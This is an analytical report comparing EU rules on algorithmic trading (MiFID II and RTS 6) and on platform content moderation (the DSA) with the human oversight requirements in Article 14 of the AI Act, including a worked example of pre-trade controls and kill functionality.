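# Did EU rules on algorithmic trading and online platforms shape human oversight in the AI Act?

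## The three laws and what would count as influence

The European Union (EU) adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), its general law on AI, in 2024. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems in use. A system counts as high-risk because of its purpose, such as screening job applicants, or because it forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Two other EU laws deal with people's control over automated systems. MiFID II covers, among other things, firms that trade by algorithm on financial markets, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms, including the software they use to filter and remove content. The trading rules were in force before the European Commission drafted the AI Act, and the DSA went through the EU's institutions at about the same time as the AI Act. Either law could therefore have shaped Article 14 or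 the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk AI.

### What each law covers

MiFID II, the European Union's second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (formally *Directive 2014/65/EU*, 2014), sets the terms on which firms may provide investment services and run trading venues. It binds investment firms, market operators such as stock exchanges, and firms from outside the EU that work through an EU branch. Article 17 covers algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. A directive takes effect through national legislation, so national financial supervisors enforce MiFID II, and the European Securities and Markets Authority coordinates them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6 (short for "regulatory technical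 standard"), contains the detailed rules. Among other things, it requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time and to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) applies to companies that carry or host other people's content. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a summary of the final text, singles out "online platforms, such as social media and marketplaces". The main duties on moderation are to give users reasons for restricting their content, let them complain, and publish information on how the service moderates. Each member state has an authority that enforces the DSA, while the Commission supervises very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

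The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and adds lighter transparency duties and rules for general-purpose models. It also covers importers and distributors, but most duties fall on providers and deployers, which Article 3 defines. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The current wording is in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both. The Commission's 2021 proposal called the deployer the "user". *On the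 Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) explains that the European Parliament preferred "deployer", which avoids confusion with the end user.

MiFID II and the DSA do not divide responsibility between the provider that makes a system and the deployer that uses it, as the AI Act does. An investment firm answers for the algorithms it trades with whether it wrote or bought them, and a platform answers for its moderation in the same way. The AI Act divides responsibility because it follows EU product law, which requires a manufacturer to make a machine safe before anyone buys it. Anyone adapting a trading duty for the AI Act would have had to split it between provider and deployer. A single rule in RTS 6 may therefore have counterparts in two articles of the AI Act, and a search for parallels in Article 14 alone would miss some of them.

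Enforcement of the AI Act is also divided. National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that polices product safety, do most of it. Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 make the AI Office, part of the Commission, responsible for some systems. The new Article 75(1), reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the Office the only supervisor of AI systems that are, or are built into, very large platforms and search engines. The Office also supervises most systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group.

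### The order of events

The Commission drafts EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend and adopt them. An earlier law can therefore influence a later one through the draft or through the amendments, which are written at different times.

The Commission proposed MiFID II in 2011, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *High frequency and algorithmic trading obligations* (2014). The directive is dated 15 May 2014. The Commission adopted RTS 6 on 19 July 2016, and firms had to comply with it from 3 January 2018.

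Preparatory work on AI began that year, when the Commission set up its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff document that accompanied the AI Act proposal, describes the next steps. The expert group revised its draft ethics guidelines in light of more than 500 submissions and published them in April 2019. More than 350 organisations then tested a checklist for applying the guidelines. The Commission's White Paper on AI, published on 19 February 2020, drew over 1,250 comments. In October 2020 the Parliament adopted a resolution on the ethics of AI that included a complete draft regulation, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021).

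The Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020 and the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Parliament and the Council moved faster on the DSA and signed it on 19 October 2022. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the two institutions signed the Act on 13 June 2024. Article 14 is not yet binding. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I.

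When the Commission published its draft of Article 14, investment firms had been working under RTS 6 for more than three years, and supervisors had been able to see how its controls performed. The DSA was a four-month-old proposal that nobody yet had to comply with. There was little more experience of it by the time negotiators closed the AI Act. Most of the DSA applied only from February 2024, and very large platforms came under it four months after the Commission designated them, as Digital Watch's *EU's DSA published in the Official Journal EU* (2022) reported, which for the first of them meant August 2023. The drafters of the AI Act could therefore draw on both the text of the trading rules and a record of how it worked, but only on the text of the DSA. That text was final from October 2022, so the Parliament and the Council had more than a year in which they could have copied from it.

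### Three kinds of human involvement

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people understand, monitor, correct or stop an automated system while it is in use. Article 14, as reproduced in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), likewise requires that people can oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a similar definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025): the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The paper concentrates on oversight in real time, because a person can then still act before an output takes effect.

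*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person who works as a gate from one who works as a switch. With a gate, nothing happens until the person acts, as when a loan officer has to sign before the bank refuses a loan. With a switch, the system runs by default and the person can interrupt it, as a risk manager can with a trading algorithm that sends thousands of orders. The paper classes the oversight that Article 14 demands as a switch, which means the person does not have to approve everything the system produces. It adds that the person also needs the information, authority and preparation to intervene.

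Reviewing one decision afterwards does not correct the system that made it. A moderator who reviews a deleted post after its author complains can restore it, but the deletion has already had its effect, and the system goes on deleting other posts as before. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also concerns single decisions, but at the moment they are made. It restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing where they significantly affect a person. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), points out that an organisation cannot escape this rule by adding a person who merely passes the result along, because the person must have actual influence on the outcome. A clerk can satisfy that test in every case and still have no way of noticing that the system as a whole has gone wrong.

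Reporting on supervision covers the logs, annual self-assessments, transparency reports and technical files in which an organisation describes its controls. These help inspectors, and they help the organisation if someone reads them and changes the system as a result. Baum and Laux count such periodic review as a delayed form of oversight, because the reviewer can adjust the system's future behaviour even though past decisions stand. A report that leads to no change only describes the controls. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) calls for proper documentation of oversight, but also observes that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on design and implementation in practice.

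A comparison of the three laws goes wrong if it treats reviewing a decision, controlling a system and keeping records as the same activity. The DSA's complaint rules and Article 14 of the AI Act could both be summarised as "human oversight", but the complaint rules give a user a second look at one result, whereas Article 14 is about whether somebody can understand and halt the system. Similarly, a trading firm's duty to write an annual assessment and a provider's duty to keep technical documentation both concern records, so a match between them would prove nothing about control.

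### Four kinds of influence and the evidence for each

An earlier law can shape a later one in four ways. The drafters may copy its duties, treat it as a reason to leave a subject out, make the later law defer to it, or learn from its failures.

By influence, most people mean copying, which is the hardest kind to prove. The best evidence is a drafting document that names the earlier law as a model. Without one, a claim of copying needs wording that is both shared and unusual, the right order of dates, and no nearer source, meaning a document that the drafters acknowledged using or one closer in subject. The "stop" button in Article 14 shows why the last condition matters. RTS 6, which came earlier, requires a kill functionality. But EU law has required emergency stops on most industrial machinery for decades, and the Commission proposed a new machinery regulation alongside the AI Act. The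 trading rules are therefore one of several possible sources for the button, and machinery law is a nearer one.

Drafters omit subjects for many reasons, so an omission is evidence of influence only if they stated why they made it. The impact assessment gives a reason for trading. The Parliament had put trading on its list of high-risk uses, and the Commission kept it off its own list on the ground that RTS 6 already regulates it "extensively". The Commission left out military uses because they belong to the EU's foreign and security policy, and taxation because it saw too little evidence of harm from AI there and considered existing law sufficient. The trading example is firm proof that trading rules influenced the scope of the AI Act, but not that anything in Article 14 comes from them. If anything, it gives a reason to doubt that, since the drafters had set trading aside.

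The plainest form of deference in the law is a deemed-compliance clause, which treats a duty under one law as met when the organisation meets a duty under another. The 2026 amendments added one, under which high-risk systems that satisfy the EU's cybersecurity regulation for digital products "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A recital in the same amendments, which explains the law without imposing duties, contains a looser version for the DSA. For AI on very large platforms, the DSA's risk assessments, mitigating measures and audits are to be the "first point of entry" for examining the system. Such clauses show how two laws fit together once both exist, but they cannot show what the Commission's staff had in mind in 2021, especially when they were added five years later.

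Showing that a failure served as a warning requires a weakness known before the drafting, a provision that addresses it, and a document that connects the two. The DSA came too late to provide such a warning. The experience of automated moderation available in 2021 came from platforms' own practice and from national laws, such as Germany's 2017 act on social networks. The trading rules came early enough, so the case for their influence depends on the connecting document. Without it, a provision may just as well address the same problem in another field. The EDPS, for example, illustrates automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, with radiologists and police officers rather than traders. Where the AI Act repeats a weakness of the trading rules, influence can't be ruled out either, because the drafters may have overlooked the weakness or known of it and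 judged the remedy too burdensome.

Similarity alone is weak evidence of influence in any of these cases, partly because anyone writing rules for a person who supervises a machine will probably require understanding, monitoring and the power to stop it. EU laws also share standard wording. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for product safety legislation, so a phrase common to the AI Act and another EU law may come from a shared source. Similar ideas were also circulating outside the EU. The Commission's impact assessment described its requirements for AI as largely consistent with the principles of the OECD, a Council of Europe recommendation of April 2020 and a US executive order of December 2020.

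A lack of citations does not rule out influence, since officials read more than they cite. The Commission's staff plainly knew the trading rules, because the impact assessment mentions them as an example of regulating AI sector by sector. But knowing a law does not mean borrowing its duties, so the drafters' purpose in citing it matters. The amendments are harder to trace than the proposal, because the Parliament and the Council worked out the final compromise in informal talks that leave much less on the public record. For a phrase that first appeared at that stage, the only evidence may be similar wording and a plausible date, which can show that borrowing was possible but rarely that it happened.

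## How MiFID II keeps people in control of trading algorithms

### What counts as algorithmic trading

MiFID II's algorithmic trading rules apply when a computer decides at least one part of an order "with limited or no human intervention". Article 4(1)(39), in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lists these parts as whether to place the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to an exchange, confirm them or process completed trades. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2017), which fills in several of the directive's definitions, treats human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any one stage of an order according to pre-determined parameters.

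A firm therefore can't escape the rules by having a trader approve each order. In a briefing for national supervisors dated 26 February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority, ESMA (2026), expected some firms to argue that they do not trade by algorithm because a person authorises every order. It rejected this argument because the algorithm has still set the order's parameters. The rules don't cover a program that only points out an opportunity to a trader, who then places the order by hand. By contrast, the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions doesn't apply when a person has real influence over the outcome.

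The briefing is guidance on how to read the rules, and ESMA (2026) called it a "nonbinding convergence tool." The briefing followed a 2024 exercise in which national supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17(1) of MiFID II requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have "effective systems and risk controls". Its trading systems must be resilient, have enough capacity, and operate within suitable thresholds and limits. They must not send erroneous orders or otherwise contribute to a disorderly market. The firm must also have controls to prevent the use of its systems for market abuse, test and monitor those systems, and have a plan to keep operating when they fail. The European Union's *Amendments to Directive 2014/65/EU* (2022) linked the parts on resilience and continuity to a separate regulation on digital resilience in the financial sector.

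Under Article 17(2), the firm must notify its supervisor that it trades by algorithm. The supervisor may then require a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits, main controls and tests, and may ask for further information at any time.

None of this specifies who in the firm must do the work. Article 17 requires proper monitoring but does not mention staff, so a firm could read it as a demand for good software. The duties that involve particular people are in RTS 6, which ESMA drafted. The European Commission adopted it as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), later numbered 2017/589.

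### The people a firm must have

Article 1 of RTS 6 requires firms to have a formal governance arrangement with clear lines of accountability and procedures for approving the development, deployment and updating of algorithms and for solving problems found in monitoring. Staff must be able to seek and carry out instructions quickly. The firm must also separate its trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Under a recital, the firm should also depend less on any single person or unit.

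Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the law, need at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. They must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail. Article 2 also requires them to have, at all times, either direct access to the kill functionality, which cancels the firm's orders, or contact with someone who has that access. If the firm outsources compliance, it must give the contractor the same information it would give in-house staff.

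Article 3 requires "a sufficient number of staff" to manage the algorithms, without giving a figure. They need technical knowledge of the systems, the firm's monitoring and testing, and its trading strategies, and must know its legal obligations. The firm must define the skills it needs, train staff and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff must be able to follow up automatic alerts and have "sufficient authority to challenge" those who run the trading. Without that authority, a junior risk officer could spot a malfunction and still defer to the trader whose algorithm caused it.

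RTS 6 is more specific about sign-off. A person designated by senior management must authorise every new algorithm that leads to the execution of orders, and every substantial update. A designated person must also review material changes to the live trading environment before the firm makes them. The firm has to record when it changed the software, what changed, who made the change and who approved it, so that a supervisor investigating a fault can trace it to those two people.

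The person who signs off on an algorithm is supposed to have test results to rely on. RTS 6 requires firms to test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, to ensure that it does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working in stressed markets and can be switched off where necessary. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates properly with the exchange's systems. Before launch, the firm sets limits on how many instruments the algorithm may trade, on the price, value and number of its orders, on the positions it may build up and on how many venues it may use. A recital calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage. Software that only picks investments, which people then trade by hand, is exempt from the testing requirements.

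ESMA also warns in its briefing that a series of small recalibrations may add up to a material change to an algorithm, even if none is big enough by itself to trigger a new test. ESMA lists changes after which firms should consider retesting, including new kill-switch logic, a different data supplier and a retrained machine-learning component.

### Who answers for bought-in software

Many firms do not write their own algorithms. Under Article 4 of RTS 6, a firm that buys trading software or hardware, or outsources its operation, "shall remain fully responsible" for meeting the rules. It must have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. A vendor may supply a test environment, but the firm remains responsible for the tests. If a bank buys an algorithm that then floods an exchange with faulty orders, the supervisor pursues the bank. The software company has no duties under RTS 6 unless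 it is itself a firm under the trading rules.

A firm that buys a trading algorithm may be unable to inspect its inner workings. ESMA accepts this and lets firms meet some technical requirements through a contract in which the vendor promises that its system complies. Such a promise gives the firm a claim against the vendor if something goes wrong, but it does not help a trader understand how the algorithm works. ESMA therefore expects the firm to be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the vendor's consent, and to have access to data, test documents and records. The firm must also help set the pre-trade controls, so that the limits match the risk it is prepared to take.

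RTS 6 takes a similar approach to firms that let clients use their access to an exchange. With direct electronic access, a client sends orders under the firm's trading code. The firm must investigate the client beforehand and pass all the client's orders through its own pre-trade controls, even if the client has controls too. Only the firm may change the limits in its controls. According to ESMA, a client that is an authorised investment firm is also directly responsible for following the rules, but this does not relieve the firm providing access of its own responsibility.

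### One order, from the algorithm to the exchange

Suppose an investment firm has to buy 200,000 shares, trading at €50 each, for a pension fund. A single €10 million order would push the price up, so a trader gives the job to an execution algorithm. It splits the "parent" order into 500 "child" orders of 400 shares and sends one every 30 seconds, over a little more than four hours. These figures are invented. RTS 6 prescribes the types of limit, but each firm sets the numbers.

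The first child order is for 400 shares at €50.02. Before it can reach the exchange, the firm's system checks it against the limits that Article 15 requires.

| Pre-trade control | The firm's limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | 2% either side of the last traded price, so €49 to €51 | €50.02 |
| Maximum order value | €500,000 | €20,008 |
| Maximum order volume | 8,000 shares | 400 shares |
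| Message limit | 20 messages per second | One message every 30 seconds |
| Repeated execution throttle | 100 child orders, after which the system disables the algorithm | First of 500 |

A message is a new order, a change to an order or a cancellation. The European Commission treats an average of two messages per second in a single instrument as a high rate, which is one of the defining features of high-frequency trading. The throttle limits how many times a strategy can repeat before a designated member of staff has to re-enable the algorithm. In this example, staff re-enable it four times before the job is done, about every 50 minutes.

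Until the trader starts the algorithm, people are in control and can take as long as they want. The trader can choose another algorithm, change the instructions or refuse the job. Once the algorithm is running, it sets the price, quantity and timing of each child order, and the system checks the order against the limits, all in a fraction of a second. No one sees the order before it is sent.

Article 48 of MiFID II, also amended in 2022, requires the exchange to make its members test their algorithms and to be able to slow the flow of orders when its systems risk reaching capacity. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) covers the organisation of trading venues in more detail. If somebody is already offering the shares at €50.02, the exchange can match that offer with the firm's order at once, and cancelling the order cannot then undo the trade. Otherwise the order waits on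 the exchange, and the firm's staff can withdraw it until a seller accepts the price. That may take an hour or a few thousandths of a second, so how long staff have depends on the market.

### What happens to a blocked order

If a faulty data feed makes the algorithm calculate a price of €53, the system automatically blocks the order because the price is above the €51 ceiling. Article 15(6) allows the firm to submit a blocked order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the request and a designated individual must authorise it. The order stays blocked until they act. They can take as long as they need, although the price may move in the meantime.

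ESMA's briefing, unlike RTS 6, calls these controls "hard blocks" and "soft blocks". It treats hard blocks as compulsory and soft blocks as strongly recommended. A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override, and ESMA doesn't count a control that the trading desk can switch off as one. Even with another person's consent, a trader cannot exceed the limit unless the limit itself has first been thoroughly reviewed, and any revision should involve risk management and compliance. Traders must not split an order to get round the block. Where possible, ESMA wants the limits coded into the algorithm, so that it can't produce an order beyond them.

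A hard block therefore stops the trader, but the firm can still let the order through. The trader has to persuade people with other responsibilities, and one of them has to approve the exception in their own name. How well this works depends on whether those people examine the order or simply approve it, and rules about their job titles cannot ensure that they examine it.

Soft blocks have lower thresholds and warn that an order is nearing a limit. Our firm might set one at 1.5% from the last traded price, so that an order at €50.80 triggers an alert before it is sent. The trader may override the alert, but ESMA recommends that this take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details, so that the trader cannot dismiss the warning without reading it. Cases such as a mistaken Citigroup order in May 2022 show the reason for this recommendation. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the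 staff who monitor trading, because a series of near misses may reveal a fault that a single order would not.

ESMA also wants firms to apply the limits to the parent order as well as to its parts. Each of our child orders is worth about €20,000 and passes easily. If a programming error made the algorithm restart the job after finishing it, the second round of child orders would pass just as easily. A running total lets the system stop the algorithm when it reaches the 200,000 shares the client asked for.

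### Monitoring and the kill functionality

A firm must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time while it is sending orders. ESMA reads Article 16 as requiring two lines of defence: the trader in charge of the algorithm, and either the risk management function or an independent risk control function that does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. The head of the trading desk is too close to the traders to fill the second role, and an IT department lacks the power to challenge them. Supervisors and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its emergency contacts outside trading hours.

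RTS 6 requires alerts to appear within five seconds of the event that causes them. It sets no such deadline for staff, who must respond "in a timely manner". The firm must take remedial action, up to an orderly withdrawal from the market, "as soon as possible" after an alert.

Under the invented limits, a fault could make the algorithm send a child order every tenth of a second instead of every 30 seconds. Each order would be within the limits on price, value and volume, and ten messages per second is only half the message limit. If the alert arrived at the last permitted moment, after five seconds, the algorithm would already have sent 50 orders for a total of 20,000 shares, worth about €1 million. After ten seconds it would reach the throttle, and the system would disable it at 40,000 shares, leaving the trader only five seconds to act. With a throttle of 1,000 orders instead of 100, the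 trader would have 45 seconds, because the algorithm would run until it reached the limit of 200,000 shares on its running total. By then it would have done four hours' buying in 50 seconds. The time a person has to intervene thus depends largely on limits that someone chose weeks or months earlier.

If the trader does act, the strongest tool is the kill functionality. Under Article 12, the firm must be able to cancel its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, either all of them or only those from one algorithm or on one exchange. It must therefore know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it would have to cancel everything to stop one faulty algorithm.

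The kill functionality defined in Article 12 cancels waiting orders but does not stop the algorithm. Other articles require that the firm can switch an algorithm off without creating disorderly conditions in the market. In the example, a trader who cancelled the waiting orders but left the algorithm running would see a new order a tenth of a second later. A firm can build one control that does both, and a sensible firm probably would. The power to recall what a system has already sent out matters more for the comparison with the AI Act, because many kinds of machine have a stop button but few can take back something they have already released.

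The kill functionality cannot cancel an order that has already executed, so the firm then relies on slower controls. It has to track its market and credit risk continuously and compare its records with those of exchanges, brokers and others. If one of these checks reveals a problem, the firm must take appropriate action, which may mean adjusting the algorithm or shutting it down. Another automated system looks for signs of market manipulation and must produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process involves manual work. Staff report suspicious trades to compliance, which decides what to do about them, including whether to notify the authorities.

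### The annual self-assessment

Under Article 9, the firm must review and validate its algorithms and strategies every year, along with its governance and approval procedures, continuity plans and overall compliance with Article 17. The risk management function writes a validation report, drawing on staff with technical knowledge, and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. The internal audit function, if the firm has one, audits the report, and senior management must approve it.

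The assessment includes a stress test. The firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and twice its highest trading volume in that period. The tests also cover its controls, including the kill functionality and the monitoring, since these may work under normal load but fail when the system is overloaded. ESMA regards the message test as fairly straightforward and the volume test as harder, because the volume test involves the full cycle from generating an order to processing the trade. For the volume test, it accepts a reasonable level of assurance.

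ESMA expects a firm to state in its report whether it complies with each relevant article of RTS 6. A firm that considers a type of pre-trade control irrelevant to its business should justify the omission there. Article 9 does not require the firm to send the report to its supervisor, but the supervisor can use Article 17(2) of MiFID II to request information about the firm's controls.

On paper this goes further than record-keeping, because the firm "shall remedy any deficiencies" that the report identifies. That makes the review a case of the delayed oversight that Baum and Laux describe. But the firm also decides whether there are any deficiencies, so much of the review's effect depends on how willing the risk function is to report ones that will cost the trading desk money.

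### AI in trading algorithms

MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention AI. ESMA's briefing notes that trading systems that meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system must also comply with the Act, and that firms should build its requirements into their existing RTS 6 governance arrangements. The Act's effect on trading systems is limited for now because trading is not on its high-risk list, but systems that interact directly with people may still come under its transparency rules.

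For the rest, ESMA relies on duties that the Commission adopted in 2016. Supervisors should check how a firm takes its use of AI into account in the annual self-assessment. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of the algorithms, and ESMA concludes from this rule that the algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This conclusion goes well beyond the rule, because Article 2 covers what staff know and places no condition on how anyone builds an algorithm. A firm could reply that its compliance officers understand in general how it trained, tested and limited a neural network, even if nobody can explain why the network favoured a particular trade.

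ESMA's advice on pre-trade controls has a firmer basis in the text. Some firms now use neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often with no human intervention. ESMA expects firms to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on when they set their limits. The system can then enforce those limits without anyone understanding the model. A price collar that blocks an order at €53 does so whether the price came from a simple formula or a neural network. Someone monitoring the algorithm will find it harder to decide whether to shut it down if it uses a neural network, because unusual trading may be a malfunction or a strategy that nobody at the firm had foreseen.

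## What the Digital Services Act asks of people in content moderation

RTS 6 requires trading firms to have staff who monitor their algorithms in real time, but the DSA has no equivalent rule for the software that filters posts on online platforms. Most of its provisions on automated moderation require companies to disclose information, and the only one that requires a person to be involved in moderation decisions applies after a user has complained.

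Article 3 of the DSA defines content moderation as activities, "whether automated or not", that aim to detect, identify and deal with illegal content or content that breaks a company's own terms. This includes removing a post, showing it to fewer people, cutting off the author's income from it or suspending the account. The law doesn't oblige companies to filter, because Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users post. Companies that choose to filter keep their protection from liability for users' content if they act diligently and in good faith. Recital 26, which imposes no duty, gives the example of taking reasonable steps to make automated tools reliable enough to keep errors to a minimum.

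### What companies must disclose

Article 14 of the DSA, not to be confused with Article 14 of the AI Act, covers the terms and conditions of all intermediary services, from internet access companies to social networks. These must describe the tools used for moderation, "including algorithmic decision-making, and human review". A company can comply by explaining that software removes certain posts and that employees look at complaints.

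Under Article 15, all but small companies must publish a report on their moderation at least once a year. It must describe any automated tools, their exact purposes, their accuracy, their possible error rate and any safeguards. It also covers the training of moderators, the number of notices that software processed, and how many decisions the company reversed after complaints. A safeguard could be an employee who checks the software's decisions, but the company only has to report the safeguards it has. To estimate the error rate, however, somebody has to compare a sample of the software's decisions with the right answers. Article 15 does not specify how to do this, or what should happen if the rate is high.

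Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting service, a company that stores users' content, that something on it is illegal. The company must decide on the notice in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner". If it uses software to process the notice or make the decision, it must tell the sender, but no employee has to read the notice.

A hosting service that restricts a user's content or account must also send the user a statement of reasons under Article 17. The statement must give the facts, the rule that the user broke, the ways to contest the decision, and whether software detected the content or played a part in the decision. Spam is exempt. According to recital 54, the duty covers restrictions imposed "exclusively by automated means", so the legislators expected companies to remove some posts without human involvement. They required companies to explain these removals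 but did not require a person to check them first. Online platforms must also send their statements to a public database, which researchers have used to study how platforms report automation.

These four articles create reporting duties. They matter for control mainly because users can't contest a removal they don't know about.

### When a person must take part

Online platforms are hosting services that spread users' content to the public. Under Article 20, all but small platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. People whose notices the platform rejected can also complain. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. It does not define the qualifications, and its wording allows software to do most of the work while staff supervise.

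A user who still disagrees can go to court or to an independent dispute settlement body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. Complaints and disputes both allow review of a single decision after the platform has made it. Article 12 separately requires companies to offer users a means of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools, but it does not give the employees who respond any power over moderation.

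### Extra duties for very large platforms

Very large platforms and search engines must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression. Article 34 requires the companies to consider how their moderation systems affect the risks and to account for differences between languages. For example, the assessment should cover a filter that wrongly removes many lawful posts in Maltese.

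Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. The possible measures it lists include changing moderation processes and the resources devoted to them, testing and adapting algorithms, and strengthening the supervision of any activity. Recital 87 also mentions moderators' training and local expertise. In the Maltese case, the platform could hire more Maltese speakers or retrain the filter without changing its staff.

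This review also happens afterwards, except when the assessment comes before a launch. Unlike a complaint, it concerns the whole system, so it can change how the filter treats every later post. It therefore resembles the delayed oversight that Baum and Laux describe. An independent auditor checks each year whether the company meets its duties. If the opinion is not fully positive, the company must carry out the auditor's recommendations or explain why it has not.

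Article 42 also requires very large platforms to publish their moderation reports every six months. The reports must state how many people moderate EU content in each official language, what qualifications and language skills they have, and what training and support they receive. They must also break down the accuracy of the platform's software by language. A reader could then see that a platform has few Estonian-speaking moderators and a filter that performs badly in Estonian. Article 42 sets no minimum for staffing or accuracy, although the same figures might show that the platform's measures under Article 35 are inadequate.

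### No duty to be able to stop the software

Articles 11 to 26 and 34 to 42, which contain the main duties on moderation and systemic risk, do not require a platform to have someone who can halt a moderation system or withdraw its decisions in bulk. Withdrawing decisions in bulk would be the nearest equivalent of cancelling a trading firm's orders.

Article 35 comes closest to requiring that people be able to shut down a filter. A very large platform might respond to a risk by assigning staff to watch its filters and letting them switch off a faulty one. If a filter were removing thousands of lawful posts, the Commission might argue that no other measure would be effective. That argument would depend on the facts at one platform, whereas RTS 6 requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill functionality.

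In a crisis that threatens public security or health, Article 36 lets the Commission order very large platforms to take measures against the threat. An order lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more. But the platform chooses the measures, and the order gives its staff no control over the software.

The compliance officers that Article 41 requires are more like the staff of a trading firm. They must be independent of the company's operations and have "sufficient authority, stature and resources". RTS 6 requires similar authority, but it also puts the kill functionality within reach of compliance staff. The DSA instead gives compliance officers access to the company's management. They must check that the company obeys the law, but they need not monitor the filters themselves.

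Article 14(4) is difficult to read as a general requirement that people supervise moderation software. It requires companies to enforce their rules diligently and proportionately, with regard to users' fundamental rights, and a company that knowingly left a broken filter running for weeks would hardly be diligent. But the article lets companies choose how to meet this duty, and recital 54 accepts removals without human involvement.

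Stopping a filter is also a less obvious remedy than stopping a trading algorithm. A halted trading algorithm sends no more orders, which is usually safer. When a platform turns off a filter, lawful posts stay up, but so does the abuse the filter would have caught. This may help explain why the DSA does not require a stop function. One would still be possible, because a platform could switch the filter from deleting posts to sending them to moderators.

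### What the Commission proposed in 2020

European Sources Online dates the Council's position on the DSA to 25 November 2021, the Parliament's to 20 January 2022 and their informal agreement to 23 April 2022. Anything the two institutions added to the DSA therefore came too late to influence the Commission's April 2021 draft of Article 14 of the AI Act, but could have influenced the amendments to it.

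The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on a Single Market For Digital Services* (2020) already contained most of the disclosure duties, often in narrower form.

| Duty | Proposal of December 2020 | Final text of 2022 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe moderation tools in the terms and conditions | Algorithms and human review | Also the complaints procedure | Reporting |
| Publish reports on automated moderation | Online platforms only; purposes, accuracy and safeguards | All intermediary services except small ones; also the possible error rate | Reporting |
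| Tell the sender of a notice about automated processing | Yes | Yes | Reporting |
| Give reasons for a restriction, including any use of software | Only for removing or blocking content | Also for demoting content, stopping payments and suspending accounts | Reporting |
| Decide complaints | Not by automated means alone | Also under the supervision of qualified staff | Review afterwards |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Every year | Also before launching critical features | Review afterwards |
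| Report moderators' numbers, qualifications and languages | No | Yes | Reporting |

In the proposal, the rule on complaints was the only one that required a person to take part in a platform's moderation decisions. Very large platforms also had to appoint compliance officers, and reinforced supervision was already a possible measure against systemic risk, but neither rule put anyone in charge of a filter. The proposal therefore gave the drafters of the AI Act a model for human review of individual decisions, but little guidance on how to oversee a system in use.

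The proposal's articles also set no qualifications for moderators. If the 2021 draft of the AI Act requires competence from the people who oversee AI, its drafters cannot have copied that from the DSA's rule on complaints, which did not yet mention qualifications. The Parliament and the Council could have drawn on the rule later, because they had agreed on "appropriately qualified staff" in the DSA before either settled its position on the AI Act.

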